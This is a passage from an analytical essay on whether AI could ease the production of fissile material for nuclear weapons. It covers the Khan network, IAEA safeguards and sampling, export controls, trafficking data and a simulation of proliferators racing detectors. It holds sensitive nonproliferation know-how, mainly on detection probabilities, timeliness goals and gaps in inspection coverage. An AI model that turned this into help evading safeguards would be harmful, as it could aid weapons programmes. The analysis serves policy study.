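MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about design, so their argument needs more support before it can apply to making fissile material. Wellerstein provides some. When the American government published its official account of the bomb in 1945, it could easily release the physics because physicists around the world already knew much of it. The account left out the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the construction of the production plants, the work that had taken most of the money. A model trained on public text presumably starts with a similar gap, though decades of civilian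 nuclear engineering must have filled part of it.

The role of skill makes "physical barrier" an imprecise label. A shortage of skill would remain if every treaty disappeared, so by the rough test it counts as a physical obstacle. But unlike the difference in weight between two isotopes, it can change. People acquire skill through practice, and countries lose it when people retire. If a good part of the difficulty of production comes from skill and organisation, AI could lower a barrier that most risk assessments treat as permanent.

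### Whether a model can stand in for experts

Allison and Herzog think AI might make fissile material easier to produce. They expect AI expertise to replace some of the skilled staff that weapons programmes have always needed, in the fuel cycle as well as in weapon design. Companies improve their models' mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning because customers pay for it, and those abilities carry over to weapons work, so nobody has to build an AI for that purpose. In their worst case, frontier models could match whole weapon design teams within a few years. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, went further in 2024, writing that AI assistance could let people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile material acquire weapons of mass destruction.

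That last claim goes too far, because it treats knowledge as the only thing missing. Allison and Herzog are more careful, conceding that a model's expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. Their case rests on the speed of improvement. In 2025 they could point to models that had gone from undergraduate level on some standard tests to specialised scientific skills within about two years. Models have improved a good deal since then, which helps their argument but doesn't show that the improvement extends to work in a plant.

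In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts that access to a technology helps a country very much. He divides the spread of a technology into stages. A country acquires it, puts it into regular use, and then fits it into an existing programme, while other governments react throughout. The process can fail at any point. Staff may not know how to operate the technology, the organisation may be too weak to absorb it, or a programme designed around one way of working may struggle to switch to another.

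Montgomery tests this on A.Q. Khan's network, a hard case because it is usually thought to have sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler project of its own to use them. Its centrifuge took about six years to develop, by Kemp's estimate, against an average of two for countries that worked out simpler machines for themselves.

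Khan said his Iranian and Libyan customers lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical know-how. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test a new design until 2009. North Korea did better by choosing a superior model and quickly learning to make the parts at home, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed these programmes, and expects AI's net effect to be small.

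That conclusion depends partly on institutions. Khan's customers did badly partly because American and British intelligence had penetrated the network and tracked shipments of parts from the factory. Governments then tightened export controls, and knowledge of the machines helped sabotage Iran's programme. Montgomery reasonably counts these reactions as part of the normal process, but this means that "small net effect" is not a claim about physical difficulty. Without the reactions, the effect might be larger.

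Allison and Herzog reply to Montgomery that the older cases involved complicated hardware that arrived in places where few people could use it. They say AI is different because commercial AI is everywhere, so a government probably already has people who use it well. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations.

This answers only half of Montgomery's point. A government may well have people who are good with AI but still be short of people who can run a chemical plant or tell a minister that a deadline is impossible. The drone hobbyists, by contrast, already had the physical skill the army needed. A better reply would be that a model, unlike a set of stolen drawings, can answer follow-up questions. Khan's customers could not ask why the designers had chosen one dimension over another. A model that could work out a plausible reason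 from general engineering would supply some of what was missing, even if nobody had published the original reason.

Montgomery says little about this possibility. The essay's discussion of AI is mostly about detection, such as whether software can spot suspicious activity in news articles or satellite images. Montgomery mentions that AI could help develop components, but does not consider a model that does a large share of the engineering work. The doubt about AI is therefore mostly extrapolated from centrifuges and 3D printing. The doubt about 3D printing has held up so far. Montgomery reports no evidence that it has raised the risk of weapons spreading, despite newspaper articles predicting home-made nuclear weapons.

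In the Khan story, the countries that worked things out for themselves were faster than the one that started from stolen plans, which doesn't clearly support either side. It suggests that ordinary engineers can rebuild the missing skill through trial and error, and that instructions alone can be worse than nothing. If so, help with learning from failures is more worrying than help with finding documents. Amazon and Google graded written plans and answers, which are closer to documents than to learning from failures.

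### Evidence on hands-on help

Direct evidence on that kind of help is mostly about biology. OpenAI's Astra did well on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, which is the sort of thing people mean by unwritten laboratory skill. The score suggests that at least some of this skill can be put into words and that a model can learn it. It does not show that someone reading the model's answers could then do the experiment. The Los Alamos pilot study set out to examine that question, also in a biology laboratory.

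Applying the virology result to uranium or plutonium could overstate or understate how much AI helps. Biologists publish a great deal about failed experiments, and a novice can repeat one in a few days at little cost. Much less about failures is public in the nuclear field, where a mistake can waste months of work or damage a machine. A model therefore has less to learn from, but a good answer saves more. A virology test can't show which of these differences matters more.

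The main evidence on nuclear work itself is expert opinion. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka consulted thought that AI might reduce the need for human expertise but not remove it. They thought AI would be most useful to a skilled person who can spot its errors and connect its output to the equipment. Several said that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. By the same reasoning, the states with the most expertise and money would gain the most.

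Bajema and Zarka argue largely from a lack of data. A model needs many relevant and accurate examples, and in this field those are scarce or classified. This is a good argument about specialised software that has to learn a process from records of it. It is weaker against a general model that reasons from ordinary physics and engineering, and such models have got much better since the study came out in September 2025. Bajema and Zarka relied on people who advise governments because there were so few real cases to study. That was probably the best they could do, but it means their conclusion is an informed judgement that isn't based on measurement.

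They also say that two developments would change their minds. If AI came to work with capable robots, it could take on more of the hands-on tasks. If models matched human knowledge in every field and began to advance science by themselves, programmes would need less unwritten skill. The second development looked more distant in 2025 than it does now.

### What AI leaves alone and what it might change

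However good an AI model is, producing fissile material still requires uranium, electricity, buildings and equipment. A model does not increase the amount of uranium a country can mine or import. During the Second World War, Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of all the electricity generated in the United States, and later methods still need power, though much less. AI might slightly reduce the cost of meeting these requirements, as it might for any factory.

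AI could save only some of the time a programme takes. Better advice would hardly shorten construction or the running of the plant, but it could reduce the time lost to mistakes. Pakistan took six years to develop a machine that usually takes two, which gives a rough idea of how large that loss can be. Hymans's figures allow a similar guess for a whole programme. If poor management explains the entire gap between the early and later projects, and AI somehow removed all of it, a new programme would take about seven years instead of 17. This probably overstates AI's effect, since no model is going to fix a country's politics. The samples are also tiny. Seven years would still be a long delay, but not a permanent barrier.

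A model could plausibly help first with finding errors. Mistakes in a complicated process are easy to make and hard to trace, which is one of Montgomery's reasons for expecting countries to struggle, and engineers in many other industries already use models to find faults. But a wrong answer stated confidently could mislead a team for months, and a less experienced team would take longer to notice. Bajema and Zarka worry about such inexperienced users.

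AI could change staffing more over a longer period. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its height, at most a couple of thousand of them at Los Alamos. Countries that used centrifuges have shown that programmes can now be far smaller. An AI model might do the work of some of the analysts, programmers and junior engineers these programmes still need, which would matter most to a country that has trained few of them. It would not yet replace the people who weld, install and repair equipment.

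AI could help with some of the planning, since keeping a large project on schedule is partly paperwork, which models do well. But the planning failures in Iraq and Libya came from the leadership. Kemp and Hymans both say Libya's own institutions got in the way. Montgomery adds that Libya's leaders may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, and a better project plan would have done little for a government that was unsure it wanted the project.

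## The case that treaties, inspections and guards keep the risk low

Governments have already made a great deal of fissile material, though it is hard to make. The IAEA plans its inspections in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. IPFM's estimate of 570 tonnes of separated plutonium comes to about 71,000 significant quantities. The 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium add between 10,000 and 50,000, depending on how far their owners enriched them. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to a Stockholm peace research institute's count reported in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026).

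These stocks are scarce for an outsider only because they are kept in custody. That custody has to last a very long time, since the main isotope in plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

About 430 of the 570 tonnes of separated plutonium are not available for weapons, either because the material came from civilian programmes or because governments have promised not to use it that way. The United Kingdom alone stores 140.9 tonnes of civilian plutonium, of which 21.7 tonnes belong to Japan, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Japan owns 44.4 tonnes in all, more than 5,000 significant quantities, and has one of the world's most advanced nuclear industries, so a shortage of material cannot explain why it has no bomb.

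### How inspectors keep count

A government with a standard safeguards agreement has to tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. It later supplies the layout, the expected flow of material and the planned record-keeping, and inspectors check the finished building against those plans. The government also declares its nuclear material, and the operator records what arrives, what leaves and what should remain. The operator measures the stock from time to time, and any gap between the measurement and the records needs an explanation.

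Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so inspectors may not need to remeasure a container's contents if its seal is intact. During a visit, they count items, measure some of them and take samples for laboratory analysis. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 such field checks in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

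Analysts at IAEA headquarters combine the results with satellite images and other information. Once a year the IAEA reports its conclusions to its Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. Governments then decide what to do.

The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks on how quickly a government could turn diverted material into weapon parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), and the timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, come from the 2001 edition.

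| Material | Significant quantity | Assumed conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or unused highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used fuel | The same | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

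Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers with 4 kg of separated plutonium in each. If somebody had emptied two of them, one significant quantity would be missing. Inspectors who measure 69 containers, chosen at random, have a 91% chance of picking at least one of the two. If they measure only 11, the chance is 21%. These are close to the 90% and 20% that the IAEA's 2001 glossary calls "high" and "low" detection probability. The inspectors would aim to check this store about once a month, the same plutonium in used fuel every three months, and a store of low-enriched uranium once a year.

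The containers are invented, and in practice inspectors could skip much of the measuring if the seals were intact. But the example shows how much this kind of protection depends on effort. If an agency could make only 11 measurements instead of 69, its chance of detection would fall by more than three quarters, even though the plutonium would be just as hard to make.

Plutonium is also easier to account for in containers that can be counted than in a plant that processes it as a liquid or powder, where every measurement has some error. If a plant handled 8 tonnes a year and could account for it only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore need cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as good accounts.

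### What the timetable already assumes

The IAEA bases its conversion times on the severe assumption that the government has already built and tested every workshop it needs and finished the weapon's non-nuclear parts, and lacks only the material. An AI model that helped with weapon design would not shorten these times, because they already treat the design as complete. This strengthens the institutional case, and AI developers seldom mention it.

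A model could also undermine the timetable. The 2001 glossary allows longer detection times in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there are no secret nuclear materials or activities. If AI made a small hidden plant easier to build, the IAEA would find it harder to reach that conclusion, and acting on a mistaken one would be more dangerous.

The goals are also only targets. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that in July 2025 the agency had to remind Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month goal. Even a check made on time can only warn other governments, which must then decide what to do.

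The main benefit the IAEA expects from all this is deterrence, because a government that thinks inspectors would catch it early may not start a weapons programme. The agency expects this effect to grow as its ability to detect improves, but calls it "essentially non-quantifiable". This is a problem for the former inspector, who rates nuclear risk as low because governments fear discovery. Although the number of seals and visits is public, nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start.

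Coverage is uneven too. For 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states but could draw conclusions for only 175. The other 15 still used an old version of a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material, which gives inspectors too little information. Most of the 15 have nothing to inspect, which makes this gap less serious. But a country with no declared material could be a convenient place for a secret plant, and the IAEA has treated the old arrangement as a weakness since 2005. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, inspectors check only the items listed in particular agreements.

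### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq is the most damaging case for anyone who relies on inspections. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The IAEA discovered its secret nuclear programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War of 1991 and the Security Council had given inspectors far wider powers. Part of the programme was close to research sites that the agency had been inspecting, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment.

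The inspectors were checking only what Iraq had declared. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it doesn't help the argument, because such a system deters only governments that plan to cheat with declared material. Even that deterrence failed when Iraq, in its late rush for a single bomb, tried to use French and Russian uranium that was under safeguards. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and expected a war, so the threat of a bad report to the Board probably mattered little.

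In response to Iraq's hidden programme, the IAEA began an effort in 1993 to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, and in 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that all of a state's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Inspectors also began to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. A programme like Iraq's would be much harder to hide today in a country that accepts these measures.

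But the protocol applies only to countries that accept it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that for 2025 the IAEA drew its broadest conclusion for 75 states, the same number as for 2024, and was still evaluating another 63 that had the protocol in force. An unfinished evaluation is not a sign of cheating, but it means that for many countries the agency can vouch only for what they have declared.

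Allison and Herzog find that detection has tended to improve in bursts, after a crisis has exposed a gap, whereas the commercial technology that might help a weapons programme improves all the time. Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, and the discovery of A.Q. Khan's network led to better analysis of trade and shipping data. If this pattern continued, the institutions would adapt to AI only after somebody had used it successfully. This extrapolates from a few cases, but the delay after Iraq is well documented. Six years passed before the IAEA had a model protocol, and states then had to adopt it one by one.

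### Export controls and the Khan network

The NPT also restricts trade. Its members may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material will be under safeguards. But some suppliers were outside the treaty, and members could read "specially designed" as narrowly as they liked.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has nearly fifty member governments and publishes guidelines on which exports need a licence. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended the guidelines to ordinary industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. Each government writes the guidelines, which are not a treaty, into its own law and decides how strictly to enforce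 them.

Khan's network took advantage of this by having centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, where export controls were weak, and moving goods through Dubai. It operated for years before American and British intelligence, not licensing officers, brought it down with the seizure of a shipment bound for Libya in 2003. The following year, the Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to have export controls. Until then, that duty had depended largely on whether a country chose to join a suppliers' group.

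Export licensing failed to stop Khan's network, but export controls were also the reason Libya needed Khan. Without them, Libya could have openly ordered better machines from an established manufacturer, with training and a service contract. Montgomery describes how badly Khan's customers did, and part of the reason was that they had to buy on the black market. The controls also made the buyers more visible.

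This protection is weakest against countries that don't need to buy much. Kemp's history suggests that many states could build basic centrifuges with their own industry, and parts made at home involve no shipment to seize. Allison and Herzog fear that AI combined with 3D printing will let more countries do so. They also point out that intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to find suspicious purchases in trade and financial records. That software helps only when there are purchases to find. If AI made home production much easier, export controls would probably weaken before inspections.

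### Guarding the material and getting rid of it

Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, give the plainest version of the custody argument. They accept that a group outside government might be able to build a crude device from public information, but argue that such a group generally lacks the fissile material, most of which is kept in guarded buildings. Their paper came out of a workshop series that the Frontier Model Forum funded and held with their research centre, so it is not independent support for the Forum's similar view.

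The main treaty on guarding is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987. In 2005 governments agreed on an amendment that covers material within a country's own borders, but it did not take effect until 2016, when enough states had ratified it. More than 130 states have now joined the amended treaty.

The convention sorts material into categories by how useful it would be to a thief. The top category, which requires the strictest guarding, starts at 2 kg of unused plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in unused highly enriched uranium. These thresholds are well below the IAEA's significant quantities of 8 kg and 25 kg, the amounts inspectors aim to detect. The lower thresholds are sensible because a thief could steal from several places or come back for more.

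Another approach is to remove the material altogether. Many research reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium, often in university or hospital buildings not designed to withstand an attack. Since the 1990s the United States, usually with Russia until relations broke down, has helped countries convert the reactors and ship the uranium away. These efforts have removed or disposed of roughly seven tonnes of weapon-usable material, and more than thirty countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium. IPFM estimates that about 4 tonnes of it remain in states without nuclear weapons, including 0.42 tonnes in German research reactors.

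Seven tonnes is tiny next to 1,240, but it came from some of the places where theft would have been easiest. Removal also has an advantage over guarding, because once highly enriched uranium has been diluted into ordinary reactor fuel, a thief would need an enrichment plant to make it dangerous again. That physical barrier remains even if the political agreement that created it lapses.

Plutonium has proved much harder to get rid of. The United States and Russia each promised in the 1990s to take surplus weapons plutonium out of use, but the effort has stalled. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury the surplus, and made the material available to industry instead. Russia formally left the joint agreement that October. India, Pakistan and probably Israel are still making plutonium for weapons. Guards will have to protect these stocks for the foreseeable future,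 and there will be more owners to supervise if American companies take the material.

### What smugglers have been caught with

If custody were failing badly, stolen material should turn up. The IAEA has kept a database of incidents since 1993, based on voluntary reports from 145 states. Of the 4,626 incidents recorded by the end of 2025, only 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The intent behind about a quarter of all the incidents is unknown. Most missing or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry, research or medicine, which nobody could turn into a nuclear explosive.

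Few recorded trafficking incidents involve weapons-usable material. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* counts 290 trafficking incidents up to 2019, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* quotes an older IAEA count of 17 cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium by 2001, which is higher perhaps because it classified incidents differently. More than half of those 17 happened between 1993 and 1995, when the collapse of the Soviet Union had left many nuclear sites short of money and staff. Most seizures of such material have involved grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994.

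In the early cases, much went wrong when custody weakened, but the smugglers were still far from a bomb. In May 1992, Russian police recovered 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which had come from a Russian research and production centre. A second investigation, in July 1993, found 1.8 kg enriched to 36%. The first seizure contained about 5% of a significant quantity and the second less than 3%. Police investigations recovered the uranium in both cases, so neither gives much reason to trust the accounting at Russian sites in those years.

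More recent reports offer some reassurance. The three trafficking cases in the 2024 reports involved no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the authorities seized all the material, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). Incidents of all kinds rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reporting, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). However, only 34 of the 145 states reported anything in 2025.

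A database of seizures leaves out thefts that nobody noticed or that a government chose not to disclose, and the IAEA says it does not know how many sales succeeded. But no one has used stolen material in an explosion in more than thirty years of records, and a large successful theft would be hard to keep secret from every intelligence service. Most traffickers have been opportunists with little planning or technical skill, though the IAEA has noted a few better-organised cases in the past decade. This large, badly prepared group might gain the most from a capable AI model, which could help them plan, but they would still need someone to get them into the building.

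Transport may be the weaker point. Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material in the database happened during transport, and the share has been close to 70% in the past decade. Nearly all of this was low-grade material on ordinary lorries, so the figures are weak evidence of how well governments protect a plutonium shipment.

### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There were four then, and there are nine now. Supporters of the NPT often cite the gap between Kennedy's forecast and today's total as the treaty's greatest achievement. Allison and Herzog also credit a "robust nonproliferation regime" with holding the number at nine.

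Kennedy was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, so he used the number to warn of what could happen without agreements, and comparing the outcome with it favors the treaty. A better measure is what the treaty's members did. More than 180 states have joined as countries without nuclear weapons, and only one of them, North Korea, has since built any. That record is impressive, but it overstates the treaty's effect, because India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the option of a bomb and never joined, while states that had no interest in nuclear weapons gave up little by signing.

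Many scholars think that alliances and a lack of demand explain restraint better than the NPT does, and Kemp reached a similar conclusion about the countries with centrifuges. Fear of inspectors had little to do with the decisions of South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa to stop their weapons programmes. South Korea was pursuing a weapons programme when it ratified the treaty in 1975, and gave it up under pressure from the United States, on which it depended for its defence. American pressure also ended Taiwan's programme in 1988. A timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021) records that South Africa built a small arsenal outside the treaty, dismantled it as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and joined the treaty only afterwards, in 1991.

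Still, inspections can affect demand. A government's wish for a bomb depends partly on what it believes its neighbours are doing, and inspections can settle that question. Argentina and Brazil both had enrichment programmes outside the NPT and were suspicious of each other. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and later brought in the IAEA. Relations had already improved by then, after both countries returned to civilian rule, so inspections did not end the rivalry by themselves. But they let each government check that the other was keeping its word, which made it safer to go without a bomb.

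The American guarantees work in a similar way. Washington could press South Korea only because it knew what South Korea was doing, and it could offer protection in exchange. The treaty gave it a legal standard to point to. I doubt anyone could say how much credit each deserves, and a risk assessment that cites "the non-proliferation regime" usually counts them all together.

The distinction matters for AI. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro for the view that a country needs both the wish for a bomb and the opportunity to build one. An AI model mainly affects the opportunity. Japan has had tonnes of plutonium and the engineers to use it for decades, so a better model would change very little there, but serious doubt about the American promise to defend it could greatly increase its wish for a bomb.

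## The case that difficulty and detection work as one barrier

The engineer credits physics for the small number of nuclear-armed states, and the former inspector credits inspections. A third view is that the two explanations depend on each other. Making fissile material from scratch takes years and a plant with a large staff, so inspectors and intelligence services have something to find, and foreign governments have time to react.

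Detection in turn makes production harder. A government that fears discovery has to keep its plant small and either buy on the black market, as A.Q. Khan's customers did, or make the parts itself, while one that expects nobody to look can order good equipment openly and build at full size. Allison and Herzog describe these choices using terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang: "hedging" (building up civilian technology legally while postponing any decision about a bomb), "hiding" (working in secret), and "sprinting" (racing for a bomb in the open). They expect some hedging states to start hiding if detection weakens, and some hiding states to sprint if they fear exposure.

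Difficulty makes a secret weapons programme take longer, and each extra year adds another chance of discovery. Hymans found that early weapons projects took seven years on average and later ones took 17. If a programme runs a 10% risk of discovery each year (an invented figure), its chance of finishing unnoticed is about 48% over seven years and about 17% over 17 years. If the yearly risk is only 1%, the same ten-year delay lowers that chance from 93% to 84%. Delay therefore gives much more protection when somebody is looking. The protection depends roughly on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

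### What remains when one barrier is gone

Difficulty gives some protection even without detection, so the two don't work entirely as one barrier. The Manhattan Project had no inspectors to hide from and still had to pay for enormous plants. Hymans found that weapons projects were already slowing down when inspections were weak. Delay can also help without detection, because governments change. Argentina and Brazil both returned to civilian rule before either had built a bomb. But if a government is patient, difficulty without detection only delays its bomb.

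Detection is also of some use when fissile material is easy to get, but mainly for material that inspectors already know about. For example, they can count Japan's separated plutonium and would probably notice if a large amount went missing, although a prepared government could turn that plutonium into weapon parts within weeks.

Inspectors would have much more trouble catching a secret plant that was small and quick. Allison and Herzog point out that a government can carry out the last stage, weapon assembly, in small or scattered laboratories where outsiders are unlikely to see it. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the production of fissile material. If production became just as hard to see, inspectors would lose the main thing they look for.

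Detecting a weapons programme also does little good unless somebody acts on it. Israel bombed Syria's reactor site in 2007. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009 and restarted enrichment and plutonium work within a few years, according to Georgia Tech. Other countries still monitor North Korea's programme through satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings, but the country has kept its weapons.

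The centrifuge is an awkward case for this view. Kemp argues that nearly all states could build a basic one without foreign help, and that its properties make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect. If that is right, "slow, large and visible" describes wartime Oak Ridge better than a modern centrifuge plant. Because the two barriers are linked, a technology that makes production easier and more compact would weaken both at once. Kemp would rather address the reasons governments want a bomb. In the MIT News interview, he suggests easing the security threats they face and building a stronger stigma against nuclear weapons.

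Small secret programmes do leave traces. Iran's undeclared enrichment work became public in 2002. In June 2025, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said that man-made uranium particles had been found at three undeclared sites in Iran, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). After years of consultations, Iran had still not given a technically credible explanation. The particles suggest that nuclear work is hard to hide completely, but they didn't establish what Iran had done. A programme that left no recognised trace would not appear in this record.

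Nobody could overlook a large enrichment plant, but its size can also let its owner misuse it quickly, which shortens the warning. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, describe commercial-scale plants as a substantial challenge for timely detection.

### Allison and Herzog's simulation

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the race between nuclear proliferators and those trying to detect them. It scores each side on an arbitrary scale. The proliferators' score measures their ability to evade detection with the help of AI and other technology, and it starts at 20. The detectors' score starts at 50 because specialists broadly agree that detection is ahead today.

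Capability follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off:

capability after *t* years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

The growth rate *g* depends on how fast AI improves. The ceiling of 120 represents limits on materials and output that even an excellent design assistant could not remove. Detection improves by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these increases to the introduction of environmental sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite imagery.

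The gap *G* is capability minus detection. Equation 2 in the article, which turns the gap into a chance of detection, has the wrong sign as printed, so detection would improve as proliferators pulled ahead. Equation 5 corrects the direction and adds a minimum chance of 10%:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4*G*))

On this steep curve, detectors find 98% of secret programmes when they lead by 10 points, 55% when the scores are level, and only 12% when proliferators lead by 10 points.

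The simulation also needs an estimate of how often countries start secret weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten countries have the necessary fuel-cycle knowledge and that each has a 0.5% chance per year of starting one, or 0.05 attempts a year worldwide. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered since 1991. Leaving out two that began before 1991 gives a rate of 0.06 a year. This is close enough to give some support to their assumption, but the count excludes any programme that was never discovered.

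The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is the yearly rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over the decade. In the table, "large upgrades" means a crash programme that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detectors more precise. The doubling times, the 6.27 years and the expected attempts come from Allison and Herzog. The other crossing times are this reference's own calculations from their equations.

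| AI progress | Initial doubling time of capability | Capability overtakes detection, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years | Capability overtakes detection, large upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36 months | 6.27 years | 0.17 | 10.3 years | 0.00 |
| Faster | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| Fastest | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

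An expected 0.17 attempts means about a 16% chance of at least one undetected programme in the decade, and 0.40 means a 33% chance.

The number of undetected attempts depends mostly on when capability overtakes detection. Before that point, detectors catch almost every programme, and each year after it adds roughly 0.045 undetected attempts. The slow case with large upgrades looks safer than it is, because capability overtakes detection about four months after the ten-year period ends. In the fastest case, the large upgrades delay that point by only about four months, because capability has reached 105 by year 3 and the second upgrade raises detection only to 72.

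Allison and Herzog also ran a version in which more countries try to build a bomb once proliferators are far ahead. Expected undetected attempts in the fastest case then rise from 0.40 to 1.44, or to 0.90 with large detection upgrades. The slow case hardly changes. They conclude that better detection can contain moderate AI progress, but that very fast progress would call for controlling the technology itself or making governments want a bomb less.

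### Moving the detection score and the material ceiling

The simulation can also test the interdependence view directly. The reruns below were calculated and rechecked for this reference, and they use Equation 5 with the slow growth rate unless stated otherwise.

If detection stays at 40 for the whole decade, capability overtakes it after about 4.0 years instead of 6.27, and the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.16 to about 0.27. The printed figure for the original slow case is 0.17, but Equation 5 gives 0.16. Part of the increase comes from the missing upgrades, since holding detection at its starting level of 50 gives about 0.20. In this simulation, weaker detection alone can add about as much risk as moving from slow AI to faster AI.

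If detection stays at 50 or above and the material ceiling drops from 120 to 40, capability never overtakes detection, however fast AI improves. Expected undetected attempts stay below 0.01 even with the fastest growth rate and no upgrades. Better AI gets proliferators to their limit sooner, but that limit is too low for them to stay hidden.

That low ceiling protects the world only while detection stays above it. With the ceiling at 40 and detection at 30, capability overtakes detection after about 4.8 years, and expected undetected attempts rise to about 0.22. The same physical limit can therefore protect almost perfectly or quite poorly, depending on the inspectors, as the interdependence view holds.

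The result therefore depends on whether the ceiling is above or below detection. Allison and Herzog assume a ceiling of 120 rather than measuring it, and they say openly that the number is a stylised stand-in for material limits. They varied it only between 100 and 140, while detection never rises above 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with large ones, so every ceiling they tried was high enough for proliferators to win eventually. Someone who believes that fissile material is the decisive obstacle would probably want to start with a much lower ceiling.

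The simulation is less helpful for measuring the effect of difficulty alone. Because it has no term for technical failure, setting detection to zero gives 0.45 expected undetected attempts whatever the ceiling. Allison and Herzog treat an undetected attempt as a successful one, but a secret programme can escape notice and still produce nothing. At the success rate Hymans found for projects since 1970, three in ten, 0.45 undetected attempts would yield about 0.14 successful programmes. This correction is rough and probably too large, because some of those ten projects failed after other governments discovered them.

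Of the inputs Allison and Herzog varied, the one that mattered most was how many extra attempts countries would make in response to a large proliferator lead. Making that response five times as strong more than doubled the expected number of undetected attempts. They report this for all three growth rates, but it can hardly be true of the slow case, where their own results show almost no such response. Raising the ceiling to 140 increased the risk by roughly 15% in the fastest cases and barely changed it in the slow ones.

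The results for the minimum chance of detection conflict. In one passage, raising the minimum from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases. For the same change, Equation 5 gives a cut of only about 6%. That fits the appendix, where lowering the minimum from 25% to 5% raises the risk by about a quarter. The argument for spending money to raise the minimum is therefore weaker than the first passage suggests.

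Allison and Herzog present the simulation as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. It leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, and it treats attempts as independent, though one country's secret programme could easily prompt a neighbour to start its own. The absolute numbers are therefore not very reliable. The comparison between a high and a low ceiling is more useful, because it shows what we would need to know before saying that faster AI makes undetected programmes more likely.

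### What AI does for detection

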